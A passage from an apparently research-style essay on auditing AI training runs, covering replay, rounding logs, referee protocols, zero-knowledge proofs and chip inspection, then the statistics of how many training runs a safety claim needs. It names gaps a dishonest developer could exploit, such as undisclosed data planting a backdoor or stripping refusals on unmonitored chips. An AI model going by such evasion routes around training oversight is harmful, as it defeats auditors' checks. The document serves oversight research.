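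Another rule prevents the developer from designing data to fit weights that already exist. The seed, which determines the initial weights and the data order, must be a hash of the data combined with a random number the developer chooses. Changing one character in one example would change the seed, and with it the initial weights and the data order. However, because the developer chooses the random number, a valid transcript does not show how many seeds the developer tried before releasing one model.

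These tests use about 1% of the data and add about 1.3% to the original run's compute. They can't find undisclosed data, because the auditor does not know which examples to test. Choi and colleagues simulated such an omission by secretly adding 5% computer code to one segment of GPT-2's training. The memorization test missed it, but the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and retraining exposed the difference. They acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection. This gap is serious for safety because, as *OPEN-1B* notes, a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers.

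### Recording which way numbers were rounded

An auditor could set the tolerance to zero if the replay matched the original run exactly. Deterministic kernels produce an exact match on identical hardware, but the auditor may have different chips. Srivastava and colleagues solved this problem by having the trainer record some of its rounding decisions.

The trainer computes each layer in 64-bit arithmetic and then rounds the result to 32 bits, which usually removes the small differences between GPUs. Rounding may not remove them when a value is near a rounding boundary. For example, when rounding to whole numbers, a trainer's GPU that computes 2.4999 gets 2, while an auditor's GPU that computes 2.5001 gets 3. The trainer therefore records that it rounded this value down, and the auditor rounds its own value down too.

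The auditor must not copy every rounding decision the trainer makes. If the trainer computes 2.0001 and rounds down to 2, an auditor who computes 1.9999 and also rounds down gets 1. The trainer therefore records "ignore" for values far from a rounding boundary, and both parties round those values to the nearest number as usual. Each entry is "up", "down" or "ignore", so five entries have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations and fit in a single byte.

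The method gave identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU for two models, a ResNet-50 image network trained from scratch and a GPT-2 model with 117 million weights fine-tuned on Shakespeare. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The compressed log for GPT-2 took about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights at every step. The auditor used almost none of the log, since only 20 to 25 values per step needed correcting.

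Storage would be a serious obstacle for larger runs, because the log grows with the amount of text. The GPT-2 steps covered 512 tokens each, while a typical *OPEN-1B* pretraining step covered 4.7 million tokens, about 9,200 times as many. At that step size, the log would take up roughly 180 gigabytes per step, even with GPT-2's small layers.

The log also gives a dishonest trainer some influence over the result, because the auditor follows the rounding decisions recorded in it. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this matters little, because the trainer can only choose among models that the agreed recipe could have produced, and these differ less than models trained on differently ordered data. They conclude that a client who accepts any data order should accept any of these models. This argument is less reassuring for safety claims, because models from one recipe can differ in how often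 they refuse requests. A dishonest trainer could pick an unusual one, although finding it would take many training runs.

### Two trainers and a referee

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, have two or more companies run the same training. If their results agree, the client accepts them. If not, a referee with little computing power finds out who is wrong:

1. Each company sends hashes of its checkpoints, for example 20 spread over the run. The referee finds the first one that differs.
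2. The companies repeat only the interval before it and send hashes of 20 checkpoints within that interval. Four such rounds are enough to find a single step in a run of 100,000.
3. The companies send hashes of every operation in that step, such as each matrix multiplication.
4. The referee repeats the first operation where the inputs agree and the outputs differ.

With 20 checkpoints per round, the companies repeat 1/20 + 1/400 + … of the training, or about 5%. With 100 checkpoints per round, they repeat about 1%, but storage for a model with 8 billion weights rises from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

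The procedure requires honest companies to get bit-for-bit identical results on different hardware. Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps that fixes the order of every addition. It made training a Llama model with about 1 billion weights roughly 60% slower on one type of GPU. They estimate that the whole procedure, including the second run, takes less than ten times the compute of ordinary training.

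One honest company is enough to guarantee the right result, but if all of them cheat, the referee accepts a wrong result. The method suits a client who buys training from competing providers. It is less suitable for a developer with a secret model, who would have to give the data and weights to a second company.

*OPEN-1B* used RepOps for a complete pretraining run of a model with 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens over 80,957 steps. It published a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on a single ordinary device, which computes the shares of all 48 GPUs one after another. The original training took 27.8 days, so repeating it on one GPU of the same type would take more than three and a half years. *OPEN-1B* instead asks many volunteers to check individual steps. If their checks together covered the whole run, they would detect even a single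 altered step.

This openness made the run about five times slower than an optimized version of the same training would have been. The team used a tenth of the tokens that OLMo 2 1B received in pretraining, and their model scored 50.1 on ten benchmarks, compared with 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B.

### Cryptographic proofs

With replay, the auditor has to see the data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer keep them secret. The developer publishes a short proof that a computation was correct, and anyone can check it quickly.

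The proof turns each operation into a claim that two polynomials are equal. If the developer claims a wrong result, the polynomials differ, and two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. A check at one random point therefore exposes the false claim unless the point is one of those d. The point is drawn from about 2²⁵⁴ numbers, so the chance of a false claim passing is negligible. Functions such as exponentials do not fit this form, so the developer instead proves that each value appears in a public table.

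The drawback is the time it takes to produce the proof. Arun and colleagues estimate that proving a computation takes at least 10,000 times as much work as doing it. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system needed about 15 minutes per training step for a small image network.

Fine-tuning with LoRA takes less computation to prove because most weights stay frozen. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved single training steps, each on one example, for six models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Producing the proof took 122 to 249 seconds, and the commitments that fix the secret numbers took another 156 to 554 seconds. Checking the proof took less than four seconds. For the slowest model, the proof and commitments together took about 13 minutes per example. At this rate, 10,000 examples would take one GPU about three months, although a developer could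 divide the work among many GPUs.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports much shorter times, about 17 seconds per step for a small adapter and 31 seconds for one twice the size, with 2,048 tokens of text. The final proof was about 4 megabytes, and a laptop could check it in 0.2 seconds. The two systems ran under different conditions, so their times are not directly comparable.

### Tests on post-training

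Xia and colleagues ran the most complete audit of post-training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA for 100 steps, saved a checkpoint every five steps, and planted three violations: a false loss, a false report of how far the weights moved, and a skipped update. They then locked the records and drew ten steps at random. The audit accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, where the records gave a weight movement of zero but the replay gave 0.085. Random selection did not reach the other two violations, but separate checks of those steps caught both. Training took about 363 seconds and the audit about 145, though the audit would have taken longer if it hadn't stopped at the first violation.

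Exact replay also worked on a larger scale. Across three models with 7 to 14 billion weights, all 2,100 repeated steps matched bit for bit. The auditor needed the same type of GPU and software as the provider. The provider's deterministic training and record-keeping slowed training of the 7-billion-weight model by 13% to 50%, with the largest slowdown on long texts.

Xia and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of checks by concentrating on steps with unusual losses or weight changes. This worked when the provider had secretly quadrupled the learning rate at some steps. With five such steps in 200, 19 targeted checks gave a 90% chance of picking at least one, while random checking needed 74. But skipped updates often looked ordinary, and in two of three runs the targeted method needed 92 checks to reach the same chance of picking one. An auditor does not know which kind of cheating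 to expect, so the savings are not guaranteed.

| Source | Largest language model | Training tested |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion weights | pretraining |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million | fine-tuning on Shakespeare |
| *OPEN-1B* | 1.61 billion | complete pretraining |
| Liao and colleagues | 13 billion | single LoRA steps on web text |
| Xia and colleagues | 7 billion (audit), 14 billion (replay only) | LoRA on ordinary instructions |

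The largest of these models is less than a hundredth the size of the largest DeepSeek-V4 model, which has 1.6 trillion weights. DeepSeek's deterministic kernels suggest that exact replay could work at that scale, but nobody appears to have published an audit of a model that large.

None of the tests in the table used safety data, and no published audit appears to cover preference optimization or reinforcement learning. Preference optimization should be easier to audit, because the developer can fix the pairs of answers in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, so nobody can list the data beforehand. Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their method for this reason. Deterministic generation may avoid this problem, because if the prompts and the sampling seed are fixed in advance, the checkpoint determines the answers, and an auditor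 could regenerate them during the replay. Xin and colleagues have regenerated 512 sampled answers bit for bit, though not as part of an audit.

### Runs that nobody reports

A perfect transcript describes only the run it belongs to. A developer could submit an honest transcript for one model and secretly train another. Shavit therefore proposes monitoring the chips themselves:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip saves a hash of the part of the model's weights that the chip holds.
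2. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and collect the hashes.
3. For every hash, the developer has to produce a transcript of a run that leads to those weights.
4. Governments track who owns each chip, so that nobody can hide a stockpile.

Inspectors would see only hashes of the transcripts, to protect trade secrets. The replay would run on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Developers would also have to submit their transcripts without knowing which tests the inspectors use, so inspectors could keep some tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

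Shavit calculated what it would take to catch a training run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end, with 90% probability. If there were 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an NVIDIA H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

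The proposal is a design with several unsolved parts, including how to detect false transcripts reliably. It is also poorly suited to safety training, because fine-tuning can take very little compute and Shavit says the system would not cover small-scale training. A developer could pass every inspection and then remove a model's refusals on a few unmonitored chips. To detect this, an auditor would have to compare the weights in use with the transcript's final checkpoint. This is easy if the weights are public, but if users reach the model only through the developer's servers, the auditor would also need proof that the answers come from the audited weights.

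### Proving a test result

In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer proves how the finished model scores on a test, but not how it was trained. The auditor first chooses what to measure, such as the loss on a set of refusals. The auditor reveals the prompts only after the developer has committed to the weights, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The developer then proves the score without revealing the weights.

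The time needed to make and check the proof does not depend on how long training took. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. These times come from measuring the operations separately. The proof applies to a copy of the model with its weights converted to integers, and this copy could behave slightly differently from the original.

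A good score shows that the model assigns high probability to the refusals in the test. It does not show which training produced those probabilities, or whether the model refuses when it writes its own answer. The test also covers only the prompts the auditor chose, so a jailbreak outside it could still work.

### What a verified process leaves open

A verified transcript shows what the developer did but does not establish that the training worked. An honest run passes even if the declared data contain harmful examples, and Xia and colleagues say their audit cannot detect this case. *OPEN-1B* likewise says that auditing does not remove a model's biases. Auditing does let researchers search the exact data for the source of those biases.

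If verification shows that the released model's final weights match the audited model's bit for bit, behavioral test results for the audited model also hold for the released one. But the tests are still necessary, because the same safety training can affect different base models differently. The models from Chang and colleagues' 75 pretraining runs could all have passed an audit of their safety training, yet the most effective jailbreak method often differed between them.

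## How many training runs does a safety claim need?

The number of training runs a safety claim needs depends on whether the claim is about one model or a training method. "This model refuses 98% of harmful requests" is about one checkpoint, so testers can check it on that checkpoint, and training more models would not help. "This safety training produces models that refuse 98% of harmful requests" is about a training method, and each trained model is only one example of what that method can produce. "This safety training works better than the old method" compares two methods, so it needs several models from each.

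The sample size for a claim about a training recipe or method is the number of models trained with it. Testing one model on 10,000 prompts gives 10,000 observations of that model but only one of its recipe.

### When a claim about one model relies on another

Developers often support a claim about one checkpoint with tests of a different one, most obviously when they retrain a model. Chang and colleagues warn that a new pretraining run may need its own red-teaming, in which testers search for ways to make the model misbehave.

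A safety claim about a new version can also rest partly on tests of another model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares it with the more capable Claude Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk, and reports no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 itself, so its judgment does not rest on the comparison alone. But a rare flaw in Opus 5 may be absent from Fable 5, so tests of Fable 5 give little protection against it.

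Even tests run shortly before release may use different weights from those released. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the outside evaluator Apollo Research tested a "near-final, representative version" of the model. Relying on such a test is reasonable if the remaining training changed little, but would be risky if a whole stage remained, since DPO on general helpfulness data lowered refusal by 24 to 32 points in Lu and colleagues' experiment.

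If a developer tests a safety method on small research models and then applies it to a large one, the claim about the large model depends on a claim about the method. Several small runs can show that the method works at that size, but not that it still works at a larger one, however many runs there are.

### Comparing two methods

Suppose the average refusal rate of a single model varies around its method's true average with a standard deviation of σ. If a developer trains n models with each method, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

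σ√(2/n)

By the usual 95% threshold, a difference counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A measured difference of Δ therefore needs

n = 2(1.96σ/Δ)²

runs of each method. In Chang and colleagues' models, σ was 3.44 percentage points. A difference of 4 points then needs 5.7 runs, or six in practice.

Six is a bare minimum, because the measured difference will fall below the true one about half the time. With six runs of each method, a developer would therefore miss a true difference of 4 points in roughly half of all attempts. To detect it 80% of the time, the developer needs a larger margin:

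n = 2((1.96 + 0.84)σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7(σ/Δ)²

Sweeney recommends this formula for choosing the number of shuffling seeds. With σ = 3.44, the two formulas give:

| True difference | Runs of each method to reach the threshold | Runs of each method for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 6 | 12 |
| 3 points | 11 | 21 |
| 2 points | 23 | 47 |
| 1 point | 91 | 186 |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. With only one run of each method, the difference has to exceed 2.77σ, or 9.5 points. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) applies this rule to speech models, to decide when one system treats groups of speakers more equally than another.

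Other kinds of training need similar numbers of runs. In the reinforcement learning experiments of *What Broke & Why* (2026), σ was about 5 points, so detecting a gain of 5 points took 16 runs of each method and detecting a gain of 2 points took 99. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimated σ at 4.4 points for fine-tuning a model with 35 billion weights. A 90% chance of detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, would require about 11 runs of each method, and the same chance of detecting an effect of 3.2 points would require about 40.

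That estimate of σ came from three runs, two of which scored near 76 and one 68.7. This looks more like an occasional failure than an even spread around an average, so a formula that assumes a bell curve may be misleading.

A poor estimate of σ matters because the number of runs needed scales with σ². After six runs, the 95% interval for σ is about 0.6 to 2.5 times the measured value, so the number of runs needed could be about 0.4 to 6 times the calculated number. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* used six runs and describes its results as accurate only to an order of magnitude. One result was 94 seeds, which the paper interprets as "more than anyone will train".

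*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of about 10 seeds to estimate the spread of results before choosing the final number of seeds. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, found that planning with a cautious upper estimate of the pilot's variance made the final experiment much less likely to be too small.

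### Claiming that two methods are equally safe

To test whether a cheaper method is as safe as the current one, Knopov and Shvai use an equivalence test. The developer first chooses a margin δ, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The methods pass if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely between −δ and δ. Failing to find a significant difference is not enough, because an experiment with two or three runs would miss most differences.

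The test was used to compare two ways of training image models to recognize unfamiliar inputs. The methods' average scores differed by less than 0.006, within the margin of 0.01, but each method had only two runs. With so few runs, the chance of passing the test was about 3%. Raising it to 80% would have required 12 runs of each method, even if the two methods were exactly equal.

For two equally safe methods, the number of runs needed for an 80% chance of passing is about

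n ≈ 17.1(σ/δ)²

With σ = 3.44 and a margin of 4 points, this gives 13 runs of each method. If the true difference is 2 points, the number rises to 37, because the confidence interval is then centered, on average, closer to one edge of the margin.

### Ruling out bad runs

A recipe with a good average could still occasionally produce a badly misaligned model. If a share p of its runs are bad, the probability that n runs are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

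p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*REIN* (2026) derives the same formula for repeated answers from one model. The formula also applies to training runs if they are independent samples of the recipe.

| Runs, all good | Highest plausible share of bad runs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The 26% is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A recipe that never fails would produce 10 good runs out of 10, and a recipe that fails one time in four would do the same about 6% of the time.

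A single bad run raises the limit considerably. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives the general method, which sets the limit at the value of p for which the observed number of failures or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. With one bad run in 10, the limit is 39%. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% would take 93 runs if one of them is bad, instead of 59 if none are.

These limits hold only if the tests detect every bad model. If the tests detect only 80% of bad models, the limit after 10 apparently good runs is 32%. The developer also has to define a bad run before seeing the results, since it is easy to explain away a failure afterward.

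### Why more prompts cannot replace more runs

A larger test measures each model more precisely, but the models still differ from each other. Knopov and Shvai separate these two sources of error. If n models each answer m different prompts, the standard error of the recipe's average is

√((σ² + v/m)/n)

where v is the variance of the result on a single prompt. Adding prompts shrinks only v/m, while adding runs shrinks everything.

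Suppose models comply with about 30% of jailbreak prompts, and σ is again 3.44 points. Testing one model on 1,000 prompts gives a standard error of 3.73 points. Testing it on 100,000 prompts lowers the error only to 3.44, whereas training a second model and testing it on another 1,000 prompts lowers it to 2.64.

More runs also cannot replace more prompts when failures within each model are rare. If a model fails on one request in 10,000, a test of 100 prompts will usually miss the failure, however many models the developer trains. If the developer tests both methods on the same prompts, one may do better only because it happens to suit that test. Neither more runs nor more prompts of the same kind would reveal this, so the developer needs several different tests.

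Repeating a test on the same model does not count as another training run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between repeated tests, detecting a 2-point difference between two AI agents takes about nine tests of each. Those tests can show which of the two existing agents is better, but not which training method would produce the better agent if the training were repeated.

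### Varying the right seed

The runs must differ at every stage the claim covers. Repeating only post-training leaves out the variation between pretraining runs.

Chang and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Of the variance between models from one recipe, about 63% came from the pretraining run and 37% from the post-training seed. Splitting the 3.44 points accordingly gives standard deviations of 2.7 and 2.1 points. With four post-training seeds on one base model, the standard error for the whole recipe is

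√(2.7² + 2.1²/4) ≈ 2.9 points

With a single pretraining run, the uncertainty in the result would not fall below 2.7 points, even with unlimited post-training seeds. Three separate pretraining runs with one post-training seed each reduce it to 1.99 points. The split between pretraining and post-training variance is uncertain, but in any case, adding post-training seeds does not reduce the variance from pretraining.

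Repeating only post-training is enough for a narrower claim, such as that a safety method works on one particular base model. A developer who plans to apply the method to that model may not need to know more. Estimates of rare failures are also limited to the base model tested. Fifty-nine good post-training runs from one base model rule out a failure rate above 5% for that model, but another base model could have a different rate.

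### Releasing the best of several runs

A developer who trains several models will want to release the one with the best score. That score will usually be too high, because that model was probably lucky on the test as well as better than the others.

Suppose a recipe produces models that refuse 80% of harmful prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points between models. A test of 100 prompts adds an error of about 4 points, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. The best of 10 scores is typically about 1.54 standard deviations above average, or 87.7%. Only 9/25 of the variance in scores reflects real differences, so the top-scoring model's true refusal rate is about 82.8% on average, and the other 4.9 points of its score are due to luck.

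The remedy is to test the chosen model again on new prompts. New answers to the same prompts are not enough, because a model can be unusually good on one set of prompts. Chang and colleagues used a similar method to find the prompts that worked best against each model. They chose the prompts using half of the model's answers and measured the prompts' success on the other half, so that luck in the first half would not inflate the result.

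A fresh test gives a fair score for the released model but still overstates how well the recipe usually works, because the chosen model really is better than average, by 2.8 points in the example. A larger first test would remove most of the luck but would also identify the best model more reliably. With 10,000 prompts, the chosen model's real advantage would rise to about 4.6 points. To describe the recipe, the developer has to report every run, including the discarded ones, which a verified transcript of the released run would not show.

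A developer could instead treat "train 10 models and release the best" as the recipe. One repetition then means training and testing another 10 models.

### What developers report

Developers of the most advanced models publish system cards, reports that describe a model's abilities and safety tests. These reports mostly make claims about one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions with the same weights, reports results for the model's final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 also covers tests of several earlier snapshots. Those tests show how behavior changed during training, but snapshots from one pretraining run share most of their history, so they are not independent runs.

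In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for the model's refusal rates on a fixed set of jailbreaks. These intervals describe the uncertainty in testing that model, not how much the rates would differ if OpenAI repeated the training with the same recipe. The card's sections on refusals, jailbreaks and alignment report no repeated training runs. OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in a test does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

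This is the right kind of evidence for deciding whether to release a particular model. It is weaker evidence for a system card's conclusions about the training method. For example, OpenAI attributes Astra's high refusal rates to its robustness training. One of the larger improvements was in tests by the security company Gray Swan, where the estimated success rate of attacks hidden in outside content fell from 27.0% for the previous model to 8.5% for Astra. The seed would be unlikely to explain a gap of 18.5 points if results varied between seeds about as much as they did for Chang and colleagues' small models, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much they vary. The two models also differ in many ways besides their robustness training. Repeating the runs would not separate these causes, so OpenAI would have to train models that differ only in the robustness training.

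Academic safety studies often have the same gap. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found that researchers usually run such experiments only once because of the cost. In its own five runs, raising the sampling temperature made the fine-tuned Llama models more harmful on average, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher who trained only one model could have concluded otherwise.

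### Cost and cheaper substitutes

Repeating a full recipe at the largest scale is rarely practical. On the hardware that trained the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, 12 runs of each of two methods would take about 3.7 years with pretraining included, or about 7 months for post-training alone. The time needed for the newest models is harder to judge from outside. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* suggests that OpenAI could train the next version "largely within a week", but even at that speed, 24 runs would occupy the hardware for almost half a year.

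Developers can save many runs by applying both methods to the same base models. The two models in each comparison then share the same pretraining, so much of the variation from pretraining cancels. If all of it cancels, only the post-training spread of 2.1 points remains, and the number of base models needed to detect a difference of 4 points falls from 12 to about five. The formula somewhat underestimates the number needed when there are so few runs. The variation also won't cancel completely if the difference between the methods depends on the base model, as experiments by Lu and colleagues and by Yang and Park suggest it might.

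Anyone can apply a new safety method to a public collection of base models, such as the 75 DataDecide models, without paying for pretraining. Results from the DataDecide models would apply to models with 1 billion weights, though.

A developer could also branch late in pretraining, by copying a checkpoint after 90% of pretraining, finishing each of 10 copies with a different data order, and then giving all of them the same safety training. Pretraining them this way would take 0.9 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.9 times the compute of one pretraining run, instead of 10 times. But the copies share everything that happened before the branch, and Kwok and colleagues found that small changes matter most early in training, so the branches would probably vary less than full runs. Lu and colleagues' branches differed in their data, so they do not show how much less. Researchers could measure this by comparing branches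 with full reruns in small models.

Developers could also measure the spread in small models, but it is risky to assume that large models have the same spread. In Jordan's analysis, the larger version of BERT varied ten times as much as the smaller one. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, just increasing the training data from 460 to 960 hours of speech cut the number of seeds needed from five to one.

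A developer with compute for only one extra run should repeat the existing recipe with a new seed before testing any changes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* recommends this order because its results varied more between repeats than with any change it tested. One repeat cannot measure the spread accurately, but a large gap between two runs of the same recipe is enough to show that single-run comparisons are unreliable.
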